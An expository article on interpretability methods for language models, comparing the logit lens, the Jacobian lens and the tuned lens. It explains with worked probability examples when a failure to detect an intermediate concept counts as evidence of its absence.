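# The logit lens as a robustness check on interpretability findings, and when its null results can be trusted

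## What the logit lens reads and what a null result is

The logit lens is a method for reading the intermediate layers of a language model. A language model predicts the next word from text in a long series of steps, and only the last step produces something a person can read. The logit lens applies that last step early, to the numbers the model has computed partway through, which gives a ranked list of words for each intermediate layer. It needs no training or labelled examples, so it takes less work and computation than almost any other tool in interpretability, the field that studies what happens inside such models. Researchers also run it alongside more elaborate methods to check whether a result depends on the method used. They then have to decide what it means when a more elaborate method detects a concept and the logit lens does not.

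### From text to a prediction

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each one. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step brings in information from earlier positions in the text, a second step processes each position on its own, and the layer adds the results to the vector it received. The running vector at each token position is called the residual stream. If $h_\ell$ is that vector after layer $\ell$, the vector after the final layer $L$ is $h_\ell$ plus everything the later layers added.

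Two operations lead from the final vector to a word. The final normalisation brings the vector to a standard size and multiplies each coordinate by a learned factor. The unembedding, a matrix $W_U$ with one row per vocabulary token, then turns the vector into one score per token, its logit. A function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities. The model's prediction is thus $\text{softmax}(W_U\,\text{norm}(h_L))$, and the logit lens changes one letter:

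$$\text{logit lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}(W_U\,\text{norm}(h_\ell))$$

Since later layers only add to the residual stream, this is the prediction the model would make if every layer after $\ell$ added nothing.

### The 2020 post

The name "logit lens" comes from *interpreting GPT*, a 2020 blog post by nostalgebraist. A comment under the post points to a paper on BERT, an earlier language model, that had described essentially the same technique a few months before. In the post, nostalgebraist gave the largest version of GPT-2 a passage from the abstract of the GPT-3 paper and printed the highest-scoring token for every position and every second layer. This version of GPT-2 has 48 layers, vectors of 1,600 numbers and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens.

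The earliest layers often gave nonsense. Somewhat later layers gave words of the right part of speech or register, and the layers after those gave words close to the final prediction. After "GPT-3, an", intermediate layers gave "enormous" and "massive". After "175", they gave "million" and then a comma, while the correct word was "billion". Two other plots showed the same convergence without relying only on the top word. The first showed how each layer ranked the token that the model finally predicted, and in most cases that token was near the top by the middle layers. The second used the KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and showed that the layers approached the final distribution fairly smoothly after one large jump at the first layer.

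nostalgebraist concluded that somewhere in the middle GPT-2 has a "pretty good guess" at the next token, which later layers refine. A more speculative suggestion was that the model works mostly in "predictive space", converting the input almost at once into provisional outputs. The post also carries a caveat that later users have not always repeated: the lens shows some of the information in the activations, and there is presumably more that no list of tokens would reveal.

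One example in the post raises the problem of null results. The text used the phrase "when people say plasma" and later repeated "when people say". GPT-2 correctly predicted "plasma", yet the lens ranked the word poorly at that position until the very last layers. The model must have kept the word somewhere to be able to copy it. Attention may have copied it from the earlier position only at the end, in which case the poor ranking accurately reflected what was at the later position. The word may also have been there in earlier layers, in a form that $W_U$ does not pick up. nostalgebraist leaned towards late retrieval, and found that at the first "plasma" the word kept an unusually good rank through the later layers, which is consistent with late retrieval but does not rule out the other explanation.

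Two papers that both report "the logit lens" may have ranked the vocabulary differently, depending on whether they applied the normalisation's learned factors. Those factors scale each coordinate separately, which can reorder the tokens, while scaling the whole vector up or down cannot. nostalgebraist applied the normalisation without the learned factors, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, writes the lens with no normalisation.

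### The answer and the step before it

GPT-2's guesses about the next word are easy for the lens to read because it reuses components built for predicting next words. It is harder to read a concept that the model needs to reach its answer but never writes. *J-Space* (2026), an introductory article in the community section of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, works through an example on Gemma-3-4b-pt, an open model from Google with 34 layers. The prompt is "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". A good continuation is "eight legs", which takes two steps to reach, from webs to the spider and from the spider to its legs.

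The article applies the logit lens at the last position of the prompt and lists the eight highest-ranked tokens at each layer from 15 to 30. In the earlier of these layers, the lens gives "been", "not" and "a", which can follow "has" in almost any sentence. "Spider" and "legs" appear only after layer 26, and "eight" at layer 29. The tokens appear in the order the reasoning requires, which is why examples like this are popular.

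"Eight" is the answer token, so if the model outputs it, the logit lens must show it at the last layer, where the lens and the model's output are the same computation. "Spider", however, is an intermediate. It is in neither the prompt nor the answer, and it would be wrong as the next word ("the animal that spins webs has spider"). The construction of the logit lens doesn't guarantee that an intermediate will appear at any layer. Failing to find the answer in the middle of the network is therefore a very different observation from failing to find the intermediate anywhere, even if a table records both as zero.

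On Gemma, the readout cannot rule out that "spider" is merely associated with "webs" and plays no part in the answer. There is better evidence that "spider" affects the answer for a similar prompt on a different model. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew, Pearce and colleagues (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" and swapped the internal direction for "spider" with the one for "ant". The model's top answer changed from 8 to 6.

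### The two other lenses

Gurnee and colleagues introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, to find such directions. It multiplies the intermediate vector by a matrix $J_\ell$ before the normalisation and unembedding. $J_\ell$ is the average Jacobian from layer $\ell$ to the last layer, taken over positions and a thousand ordinary text samples. It describes how a small change at layer $\ell$ changes the final vector, on average, at the same and later positions.

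$$\text{J-lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)), \qquad J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{L,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right],\ t' \ge t$$

The tuned lens is older, and comes from Belrose, Ostrovsky, McKinney and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*. For each layer it uses a matrix $A_\ell$ and an offset $b_\ell$, which researchers train so that the readout comes as close as possible, in KL divergence, to the model's own final distribution; Barez and colleagues write it, again without the normalisation, as

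$$\text{tuned lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}(W_U(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell))$$

The three lenses give different information about the same vector. The logit lens shows what the model would output if its computation stopped at that point. The J-lens estimates what the vector tends, across many contexts, to make the model output now or later. The tuned lens estimates what the model will end up predicting on this prompt. Only the J-lens was designed with unstated intermediate steps in mind.

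*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) points out that the logit lens is the J-lens with the identity matrix in place of the Jacobian ($J_\ell = I$), and that the two agree at the last layer. The last layer therefore adds nothing to a comparison between them. At earlier layers, if both lenses read the same vector with the same normalisation and the same $W_U$, any difference between their lists comes from $J_\ell$.

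On the Gemma prompt in *J-Space*, the J-lens shows "Spiders" at layer 21, ranks it first at layers 22 to 24, and then shows "legs" and "claws" at layer 25. A researcher who looked only at layers 20 to 25 would have clearly found the concept with the J-lens but got a null result with the logit lens from the same activations. The usual explanation is that earlier layers store concepts in coordinates that the unembedding does not fit.

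### What counts as finding something

Each lens scores every token in the vocabulary, and a study has to turn those scores into a yes or a no. The coarsest method is the top-1 readout, which keeps only the highest-scoring token. A finer measure is the target token's rank, with 1 as the best. Hit@k falls between these and gives the share of cases in which the target is among the top $k$ tokens at given layers. Gurnee and colleagues use pass@k, a more lenient measure that counts a success if the target enters the top $k$ at any layer.

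If "spider" ranks 40th at some layer, in a vocabulary of more than a hundred thousand tokens, the result is a null by top-1 and hit@10 but a success by hit@100. The printed Gemma lists stop at the eighth token, so they don't show whether "spider" ranked 9th or 9,000th at layer 24 under the logit lens.

A top-1 null means only that some other token scored higher, and a sentence ending in "has" leaves many good candidates. A hit@k null means that at least $k$ tokens scored higher. A pass@k null is broader because it means that no layer brought the target into the top $k$, but checking many layers also gives an irrelevant word more chances to get in by accident. A rank has no built-in threshold for a finding, so it needs a comparison, and the natural choice is a negative control, an unrelated entity of the same kind.

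Ni and Zou (2026), in *Silent Dissent*, show how much these choices matter. They gave models two-step factual questions, had scripted peers insist on a wrong answer, and checked whether the original intermediate, such as the country in a question about a capital, was still present in cases where the model adopted that answer. Their score is hit@100 for the intermediate minus hit@100 for a control entity, averaged over a band of layers. The subtraction is needed because control entities also reach the top 100 far more often than chance. The top 100 is at most 0.08% of the vocabularies they used, but on the development data for one model the control entity appeared there in 2 to 5% of readings, at least twenty-five times as often as a single randomly drawn token would. Presumably, a text about countries and cities makes the names of countries and cities more likely in general, not just the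 ones the model is using.

For Qwen3.6-27B, one of Ni and Zou's models, the score was 0.22 under the J-lens and 0.00 under the logit lens. But when they dropped the threshold and compared ranks directly, the logit lens also placed the intermediate above the control, by about as much as the J-lens did. The logit lens output therefore did contain information about the intermediate, mostly outside the top 100. The J-lens score also depends on the threshold. In the same model it was 0.41 at $k = 500$ but 0.00 at $k = 10$, so if Ni and Zou had used the top 10, they would have reported a null for the J-lens too.

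The choice of token also matters. Under the J-lens, the Gemma example shows "Spiders", capitalised and plural, so a program that searched only for "spider" might count a miss. Longer words are harder to search for because a model may split them into fragments. Barez and colleagues give the example of "photoperiodism". If only "photo" appears in the list, nobody can tell which word it belongs to. Gurnee and colleagues avoid this problem in their comparison of lenses by choosing single-token intermediates. Ni and Zou search for the first token of each content word in a name and take the best rank among them. Both rules are reasonable, but they can give different results for the same activation.

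A null result from the logit lens means only that a particular token did not pass a particular threshold at the position and layers read, under that readout. We can conclude that the residual stream does not hold the concept only if we know that the readout would have found it had it been present. To conclude that the model never computed the concept, we must also have read the right positions and layers. Barez and colleagues make a similar point about probes, which are classifiers trained to detect a property in a model's activations. They list it as an inappropriate use of probes to infer from low accuracy that the model fails to encode the property. Ni and Zou apply the same caution to their preferred instrument, the J-lens. They treat a clearly positive reading as informative, but they do not take a near-zero reading as evidence that the model has dropped the intermediate.

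Anyone who uses the logit lens as a check faces two questions. First, does a finding made with another readout still hold under the logit lens, and if not, is the problem with the finding or with the lens? Second, when the plain logit lens gives a null result on its own, under what conditions is that result evidence about the model?

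## Why the plain readout can miss content that is present

The logit lens can find a concept only if the intermediate layer holds it along the direction that the last layer uses for the corresponding word. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* states the method's assumption that every layer uses the same basis as the final one. Training does not enforce this. The unembedding receives only the final vector, so an intermediate layer can hold "spider" along any direction that later layers can read. There is still some reason to expect similar directions, because each layer adds to the residual stream rather than overwriting it. Whatever an early layer writes stays in the vector unless a later layer cancels it. The assumption is therefore reasonable near the output and less so in earlier layers.

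### What a rotation does to a token's score

Let $u_w$ be the row of $W_U$ for token $w$, and leave the normalisation aside for now. The token's logit is the inner product of $u_w$ with the intermediate vector. Suppose that this vector contains the concept with strength $s$ along a unit direction $a$, plus a remainder $e$ that holds everything else. Then

$$u_w \cdot h_\ell = s\,\|u_w\|\cos\theta + u_w \cdot e$$

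where $\theta$ is the angle between $a$ and $u_w$. If the two directions coincide, the word gets the full contribution. At 45 degrees it gets about 71% of it, and at 90 degrees it gets nothing, although a later layer that reads along $a$ still receives the concept at full strength. As *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) puts it, the lens measures alignment with one specific linear projection, which is different from asking whether any linear readout could recover the information.

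How much a lower score matters depends on the other tokens' scores. In a simplified model with made-up numbers, the vocabulary has 128,000 tokens, and the logits of all tokens except the concept's word are independent draws from a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The concept's word would score 6 if the directions coincided, so it scores $6\cos\theta$ after a rotation by $\theta$. A token needs a logit of about 3.16 to rank in the top 100.

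| Cosine | Angle | Score | Approximate rank | Top-100 test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0° | 6.0 | 1 | found |
| 0.7 | 46° | 4.2 | 3 | found |
| 0.5 | 60° | 3.0 | 170 | null |
| 0.3 | 73° | 1.8 | 4,600 | null |
| 0.0 | 90° | 0.0 | 64,000 | null |

The test gives a null result below a cosine of about 0.53. Yet at 0.3, the word still outranks 96% of the vocabulary, so it would usually outrank a randomly chosen control token. Ni and Zou saw a similar pattern in Qwen3.6-27B, where the logit lens score was zero under the top-100 rule but the intermediate still ranked above its control. A rotation could produce a result like theirs, but the similarity doesn't show that rotation caused it.

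Real logits are not independent, because related words rise and fall together and a single strong direction in the remainder $e$ can raise the logits of thousands of tokens at once. Gurnee and colleagues compared the directions that the logit lens and the J-lens assign to the same token, and found that the average cosine similarity rises from near zero to around 0.7 over the early part of the useful middle layers. In the simplified model, 0.7 is enough to rank the word among the top few tokens. Yet the two lenses still rarely agreed on the top token in those layers, so the angle can't be the only factor.

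Belrose and colleagues provide some evidence that directions change between layers. They compared the covariance matrices of hidden states, which describe how the coordinates vary together, and found that these matrices become less alike the more layers separate them. The final layer's covariance often differs sharply from those of the layers before it. This evidence concerns the overall shape of the activations, so a particular concept could still keep its direction while the rest changes.

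*Senses Wide Shut* (2026), a study of models that take in sound and images as well as text, gives a more direct example. In three models the logit lens showed almost no signal for the correct answer at any layer, while linear probes trained on the same models reached 83 to 99% accuracy. The paper concludes that the signal lies in a subspace the unembedding does not match. However, the two results are not fully comparable, because the lens was used to look for the correct answer token and the probes to detect a misleading signal. The paper bases its claim about what the models represent on the probes, and adds that a tuned lens might show more.

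### Other causes of a false null

Some concepts have no token of their own. When answering a question involved the unstated intermediate step "photosynthesis", the closest token in Gurnee and colleagues' J-lens readout was the fragment "phot". In a transcript about blackmail, the readout gave "black" and "ext". Numbers have the same problem. *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper*, a public review that Anthropic requested, points out that many models split numbers into single digits. Such a model probably has a direction for twenty-two if it computes that number on the way to an answer, but its vocabulary has no single token for the lens to show.

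The vector can also contain content for use at a later position. The review's example is "Michael Jordan plays the sport of". At the token "Jordan", the model retrieves "basketball" and "Chicago", among other facts, before reaching the words that determine which fact is needed. "Basketball" is unlikely to come immediately after "Jordan", so the model need not yet encode it in the form that would make it the predicted next word.

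The opposite mistake is to read only the last position when the content is at an earlier one. *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction* (2026) studied why models miscount. Probes recovered the count almost perfectly ($R^2$ above 0.99) from the positions where the counted items were mentioned, but the model's output, which is computed from the last position, gave wrong numbers. The study therefore applied the logit lens at both the mention positions and the last position, on 500 prompts and at all 36 layers.

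That study also dealt with a different problem, competition from other tokens. It compared scores only among the number tokens from 1 to 20, so a comma or a function word could not hide the count. In the simplified model, the word at rank 4,600 would come first among twenty candidates about half the time, against one time in twenty by chance. When the whole vocabulary competes, Belrose and colleagues found that the top logit-lens token was often the input token in more than half of the layers of BLOOM and the smallest OPT model. A concept can be present at a constant strength and still drop out of the top 100 because the model represents something else more strongly.

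Normalisation is another cause. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) writes the final normalisation in many current models as $N(z) = \Gamma z / r(z)$, where $r(z)$ is the root-mean-square size of the vector and the diagonal matrix $\Gamma$ holds a learned factor for each coordinate. Dividing by $r(z)$ cancels differences in the vector's overall scale and cannot change the ranking of tokens. But other content in the vector raises $r(z)$, which shrinks the concept's contribution to its word's logit and can push the word's probability below a threshold even if its rank stays the same. $\Gamma$ can change the ranking, and training fitted it to final-layer vectors. Belrose and colleagues note that hidden states often contain a few coordinates with very high variance, unevenly spread over the layers. A coordinate that has very high variance in an earlier layer but not in the final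 one can dominate every token's score. They also point out that if the layers the logit lens skips add something far from zero on average, the final steps have come to depend on it, and the logit lens leaves it out.

Finally, a model can use a feature without turning it into a word. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a passage in which the next word had to be an adjective. When they asked for the next word, the model supplied an adjective, but neither "adjective" nor "adj" appeared in the J-lens list at any position in the passage. When they asked what part of speech would come next, adjective-related tokens appeared at three positions. Features like this may make up most of what a vector holds, since at every layer they measured, the few most active J-lens directions accounted for at most a tenth of the variance in the activations. Correcting the angle would not reveal these features,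 because they have no output word to line up with.

### Why a word can appear when the concept is absent

The same parts of the readout can also move a word up the list for reasons unrelated to the model's reasoning, the best documented of which is word frequency. In older models such as GPT-2 and BERT, the final normalisation also adds a learned offset. *Transformer Language Models Handle Word Frequency in Prediction Head* (2023) found that this offset favours frequent words, and that the vectors reaching the last step contain very little of the offset's direction (in BERT-base, the average absolute cosine was 0.08). Applying the full normalisation to an intermediate layer therefore adds a preference for common words that the layer did not have.

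Many newer models have no such offset, but their unembedding matrices also encode token frequency. *Understanding Token Probability Encoding in Output Embeddings* (2024) found that a token's average output probability is encoded along a few directions shared by all the output vectors. An intermediate vector with a component along those directions will raise the logits of all the common tokens. *Your UnEmbedding Matrix is Secretly a Feature Lens for Text Embeddings* (2026) locates the effect at the two edges of the matrix's spectrum, the directions that the matrix stretches most and least.

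The length of a token's output vector also affects its rank. *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (2026) found that, early in OLMo-1B's training, length rises with token frequency up to about ten thousand occurrences and then falls for the most common tokens. A longer vector gives a more variable logit. In the simplified model, a token whose vector is 1.5 times the usual length enters the top 100 by chance in about 1.8% of readings, more than twenty times as often as an ordinary token. The review of Gurnee and colleagues' paper raises this as a possible reason why English words outrank their equivalents in other languages, which a reader could mistake for a sign that the model uses English internally. With a vector half the usual length, a perfectly aligned concept scores 3 instead of 6 and ranks near 170, so a rare word can give a null result even without rotation.

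Belrose and colleagues measured the overall size of such preferences in GPT-Neo-2.7B by averaging the logit lens's probabilities over many texts and comparing the result with the model's own average output. At most layers the two differed by 4 to 5 bits of KL divergence. On the same measure, the final outputs of the smallest and largest Pythia models they compared differed by 0.0068 bits.

Similar output vectors are a separate source of false positives. In the review's example, the prompt is "The capital city of the country that makes champagne is", with "France" as the intermediate and "Paris" as the answer. If the output vectors of the two words have a cosine of 0.6 and only "Paris" is present, with a score of 6, "France" still scores 3.6 and ranks around 20th, so a top-100 test would count the intermediate as found. Subtracting the rate for a control country, as Ni and Zou do, removes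 a general preference for country names but not the effect of this similarity, since the control country has no special similarity to "Paris". The reviewer thinks this explanation is unlikely for Claude because of intervention results, but found in a replication on Qwen that some pairs did look linearly related.

### Deriving the J-lens

The J-lens replaces the assumption of a shared basis with an estimate of how directions change between layer $\ell$ and the output. The derivation starts with a small perturbation $\delta$, which a researcher adds to the vector at layer $\ell$ and position $t$. The remaining layers process the altered vector, and the final vectors change at position $t$ and at every later position $t'$. For a small enough $\delta$, the change is linear:

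$$\Delta h_{L,t'} \approx \frac{\partial h_{L,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\;\delta$$

The matrix on the right is the Jacobian. Its entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the change in coordinate $i$ of the final vector per unit of change in coordinate $j$ of the intermediate vector.

To see how this corrects a rotation, ignore the movement of information between positions. Each layer then takes a vector $h$ and returns $h + F(h)$, so its own Jacobian is $I + F'$, and the Jacobian of the remaining stack is a product:

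$$\frac{\partial h_L}{\partial h_\ell} = (I + F'_L)\cdots(I + F'_{\ell+1})$$

The logit lens keeps only the identity and drops every $F'$, the terms that change a vector's direction. Suppose that one later layer reads "spider" along $a$ and writes it along a unit vector $\hat{u}$, which is perpendicular to $a$ and points in the direction of the word's output vector. The layer's $F'$ then contains the term $\hat{u}a^\top$, and $(I + \hat{u}a^\top)a = a + \hat{u}$. The transformed vector has the concept at full strength along the output direction, so the word's score in the simplified model rises from 0 to 6.

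A Jacobian from a single prompt mixes the model's general tendency to output a word with the particular use of the concept in that text. In "the animal that spins webs has", slightly strengthening "spider" mainly makes "eight" more likely, while in other texts it makes other words more likely. Gurnee and colleagues therefore average over source and target positions and over a thousand 128-token text samples to get $J_\ell$. Averaging tends to cancel the uses that differ between texts and leave the tendency to output "spider" at some later point. For Sonnet 4.5, they measure the change at the second-to-last layer by default because including the last layer sometimes added noise.

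In the resulting readout, the score of token $w$ is

$$\frac{\langle J_\ell^\top \Gamma u_w,\; h_\ell\rangle}{r(J_\ell h_\ell)}$$

so each layer has its own direction for each word, which *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) describes as the output vector pulled back to that layer. The readout goes beyond the derivation. The linear approximation holds for small changes, and the J-lens applies it to the whole vector.

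The J-lens corrects a rotation if the rotation is similar across texts. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (Ostrow, Qian et al., 2026) shows that the method favours directions whose perturbations grow across layers, stay roughly constant across positions and are consistent across contexts. If the model uses a concept differently in different texts, averaging over those texts may remove it. Errors also accumulate over many layers. According to *U-Space* (2026), a variant called the R-lens changes the gradient calculation to limit these errors and gives cleaner readouts at earlier layers.

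The averaging over later positions also addresses the "Michael Jordan" problem. According to the review, this averaging explains most of the J-lens's measured advantage, because Gurnee and colleagues found that versions restricted to the current position did only slightly better than the logit lens. They report, though, that the restricted versions still looked better in earlier layers. The J-lens does not solve the problem of words without a token of their own, such as "photosynthesis", or of features that never become words. It may weaken the competition from likely next words, but the target still has to outrank the rest of the vocabulary.

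### Short horizons and sparse concepts

What justifies applying an average of local slopes to a whole vector? Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, offer an answer. Let $y$ be the average of the final vectors at the current and later positions. The linear map that best predicts $y$ from $h$, in the sense of least squares, has the slope

$$W^* = \text{Cov}(y,h)\,\text{Cov}(h)^{-1}$$

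If $h$ follows a Gaussian distribution, the average Jacobian equals $W^*$ exactly, by Stein's identity. On this view, the J-lens shows the best linear guess at what the model will later output, averaged over positions. Two errors remain, because the later layers are not linear and real activations are not Gaussian. Yan and colleagues estimated both errors in Qwen3-8B and found that they are smaller in layers closer to the output, which would explain why the J-lens also fails in early layers.

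They then looked at which pairs of positions dominate the average. For a source position $t$ and a target position $t'$ they define the energy

$$E_\ell(t,t') = \left\|\frac{\partial h_{L,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right\|^2$$

A small share of the pairs holds most of the energy, and these pairs form two patterns. In the first, the short-horizon part, $t'$ is equal or close to $t$, so the vector mostly affects the next few words. In the second, a particular position influences many later ones or is influenced by many earlier ones. Yan and colleagues call these the sparse-concept positions and approximate $J_\ell$ as the sum of the two parts.

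If the remaining pairs are mostly noise, leaving them out should improve the lens, and it did. Yan and colleagues counted the combinations of layer and position where a known intermediate ranked in the top 10. The average count over six tasks rose from 18.7 to 22.1 when they kept only the top 20% of pairs by energy, and fell to 16.5 when they kept only the top 1%.

The two parts were hard to separate. A lens built only from pairs with $t' = t$ still scored 17.1, and one built from all the other pairs scored 15.0. But on the multi-step questions, the current-position lens dropped from 16.6 to 13.3, while the lens without the current position stayed at 16.8. Later positions therefore seem to matter most for the kind of hidden step that a logit-lens null usually concerns. These results come from one model, and Yan and colleagues describe the work as still in progress.

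### Why the tuned lens reports the answer

The tuned lens also has a matrix for each layer, so it can undo a rotation. But it is trained only to match the model's final distribution, which on the spider prompt favours "eight" and gives "spider" almost no probability. At a layer where the model has computed "spider" but not yet the number of legs, a faithful readout would show "spider", and the training loss would penalise it. The loss is lower if the matrix $A_\ell$ maps the spider direction to "eight".

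Gurnee and colleagues observed this on a question with the intermediate "Mars" and the answer "red". The tuned lens gave "red" from the early middle layers onwards, where the J-lens showed "color" and then "Mars". The tuned lens also showed "Mars" at some layers, but at lower ranks. The template lens, another method from the same paper, uses a direction fitted to the contexts in which the model is about to say a word, and it sometimes skips to the answer as well. In the earliest layers the tuned lens hardly used the vector, since its advantage over the logit lens came almost entirely from its offset $b_\ell$, which is the same for every input. This behavior is acceptable in a tool for predicting outputs, and the tuned lens was the best of the three lenses at that in every layer. But its failure to show an intermediate is only weak evidence that the intermediate is absent, and when it shows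 the answer early, the model may not have computed the answer yet.

According to the review, the J-lens escapes this problem because it uses an infinitesimal change, which is too small to set off later computation. A regression captures everything that tends to follow from a concept, including the results of that computation. This explanation is in some tension with Yan and colleagues' theorem that the average Jacobian is a regression slope when the activations are Gaussian.

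The two can be reconciled if concepts are usually either absent or clearly present. Suppose that "spider" has strength 0 in most texts and 1 in a few, and that later layers add "eight" only once the strength passes 0.5. A regression line through these cases has a slope of 1, so it turns "spider" into "eight". The local slope is zero at both 0 and 1, so the average Jacobian does not add "eight". If the strengths were Gaussian, some cases would fall near the threshold, and the regression slope would match the average local slope. The J-lens's advantage over a regression of the same kind therefore depends on the departure from Gaussian activations that Yan and colleagues treat as an error. The J-lens can still skip ahead, as the regression does, when later layers respond to a concept gradually and in the same way in most texts.

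### What the lenses have in common

All three lenses end with the same normalisation and unembedding, and all three can only return single tokens. Two lenses run on the same activations also share the layer and position, and usually the threshold and the rule for matching words. An error in any of these affects both readouts. If $\Gamma$ overweights one coordinate, or if a rare word has a short output vector, both lenses may rank the word too low. Both may also rank a common word too high if the unembedding favours frequent words. The J-lens can reduce some of these errors because $J_\ell$ changes the vector before the shared steps, but it was not built to remove them.

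The logit lens and the J-lens both use the unembedding, so they can miss the same content. The template lens doesn't use it. Instead, it has a vector for each of about 12,700 whole words, which Gurnee and colleagues made by averaging activations from passages that lead up to the word. They tested it on 126 multi-step prompts whose intermediates were one to four tokens long. It did slightly worse than the J-lens on single-token intermediates. As the intermediates got longer, the J-lens found far fewer of them, while the template lens found about as many as before. If the logit lens and the J-lens both failed to find a four-token concept, the second null would therefore add little evidence to the first.

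## What a second lens and a positive control can establish

How much a researcher can learn about a model from a null result depends on the lens's sensitivity, which is how often it finds content that is present. Sensitivity varies with the model, the layer and the kind of concept, so a figure from one study does not carry over to the next. The researcher has to measure it with a positive control, a set of cases known to contain the content.

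### The probability that content is present after a null

Let $\pi$ be the probability, before any reading, that the residual stream holds the concept. Let $s$ be the sensitivity and $f$ the false-positive rate, which is the share of cases without the concept in which the lens finds it anyway. A null can come about in two ways. Either the concept is present and the lens misses it, with probability $\pi(1-s)$, or the concept is absent and the lens correctly finds nothing, with probability $(1-\pi)(1-f)$. The probability that the concept is present after a null is the first of these as a share of the total:

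$$P(\text{present}\mid\text{null}) = \frac{\pi(1-s)}{\pi(1-s) + (1-\pi)(1-f)}$$

With a prior of 0.5, a false-positive rate of 0.05 and a sensitivity of 0.9, a null lowers the probability to about 0.10. With a sensitivity of 0.1, the probability only falls to about 0.49, so the researcher has learned almost nothing. The false-positive rate matters much less, since raising it to 0.20 only moves the first figure to 0.11. The prior also matters a great deal. If a model reliably answers a question that seems impossible to answer without the intermediate, a prior of 0.9 may be more sensible than 0.5, and then a null leaves the probability at about 0.49 even when the lens has a sensitivity of 0.9.

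Drug trials have the same problem. When a new antidepressant does no better than a placebo, the drug may be ineffective, or the trial may have been unable to show any drug's effect, perhaps because the patients were only mildly ill. The International Conference on Harmonisation's guideline E10 (2000) defines assay sensitivity as a trial's ability to distinguish an effective treatment from a less effective or ineffective one. One way to check it is to give a third group of patients an established drug. If the established drug beats the placebo, the trial could detect an effect, and the new drug's failure is evidence against it. If the established drug fails too, the trial gives no information about the new one.

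Altman and Bland made the statistical version of this point in *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence* (British Medical Journal, 1995). A trial that finds no significant difference is often too small to rule out a difference that matters. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026), which sets standards of evidence for claims about how models explain themselves, applies a similar rule to interpretability. Under that rule, a negative result supports only the verdict "not established", because it covers one intervention at one site and one strength.

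The sensitivity is itself an estimate, usually from a small number of cases. Suppose that a lens finds the content in 18 of 20 controls. The Wilson interval, a confidence interval for proportions that works reasonably well in small samples, is

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

where $\hat p$ is the observed share, $n$ the number of controls and $z = 1.96$ for 95% confidence. For 18 out of 20 it runs from about 0.70 to 0.97. With the same prior and false-positive rate as before, the probability that the content is present after a null is 0.24 at the lower end and 0.03 at the upper end. Finding the content in 90 of 100 controls narrows the interval to between 0.83 and 0.94. A single successful demonstration, such as one spider prompt, has a lower limit of only 0.21, at which a null leaves the probability at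 0.45.

A good control also can't make up for too few target cases. *Not all generalisation failures can be bought back* (2026), a study of emotion and audio that includes physiological measurements, found a clear null result, and its positive controls passed. A power calculation then showed that 30 trials per person were too few to detect any plausible effect in an individual. The paper recommends reporting such a calculation alongside the positive controls.

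### Two lenses, four outcomes

The same calculation extends to two lenses. In the following made-up example, the J-lens has a sensitivity of 0.8, and the logit lens has a sensitivity of either 0.1 or 0.9. Both have a false-positive rate of 0.05, the prior is 0.5, and the lenses' errors are independent. The last two columns give the probability that the content is present.

| J-lens | Logit lens | Logit-lens sensitivity 0.1 | Logit-lens sensitivity 0.9 |
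|---|---|---|---|
| found | found | 0.97 | above 0.99 |
| found | null | 0.94 | 0.63 |
| null | found | 0.30 | 0.79 |
| null | null | 0.17 | 0.02 |

Without the logit lens, the probability would be 0.94 after a J-lens finding and 0.17 after a J-lens null. A null from an insensitive logit lens hardly changes either figure. The second row matters most for a robustness check. If the logit lens would find the content nine times out of ten when it is present, a null lowers the probability from 0.94 to 0.63, and the researcher has good reason to suspect that the finding is specific to the J-lens. If it would find the content only one time in ten, a null is likely even when the content is present, so the probability stays close to 0.94.

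The weak part of this example is the assumption that errors are independent, because both lenses use the same activations, normalisation and unembedding. Suppose that half of the J-lens's false positives come from a bias in the unembedding and therefore also appear under the logit lens. With a logit-lens sensitivity of 0.1, the top left figure, where both lenses find the concept, then falls from 0.97 to 0.76, which is lower than the 0.94 from the J-lens alone. Agreement lowers the figure here because the logit lens repeats the J-lens's false positives more often than it detects real content.

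*Week 1* of Northeastern's course on the mechanisms of language models gives a case where this could happen. Wendler and colleagues (2024) applied the logit lens to a model translating from French to Chinese and found English words in the intermediate layers. The course page suggests that the unembedding may favour English words. If so, finding English with the J-lens as well would not settle whether the model uses English as an intermediate step.

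Agreement is also weaker evidence when one lens started out as a copy of the other. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), which studies when an open model can be used to explain a closed one, replaced the logit lens with a tuned lens on 100 held-out prompts and found no sign that the choice mattered much. That tuned lens was trained starting from the identity map, which is the logit lens, and the paper calls the check exploratory because it used one seed and a sparse selection of layers. Both lenses also read positive and negative answer labels, which the model is about to output, so the result is reassuring about that measurement but can't be extended to unstated intermediates.

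When neither lens finds the concept, both may have missed it because of the parts they share. For example, both miss a long word that has no token of its own. With a sensitivity of 0.7, one null leaves the probability that the concept is present at 0.24. A second, independent null from an equally sensitive lens would lower it to 0.09, but if the second lens misses four-fifths of whatever the first one misses, the probability only falls to 0.21.

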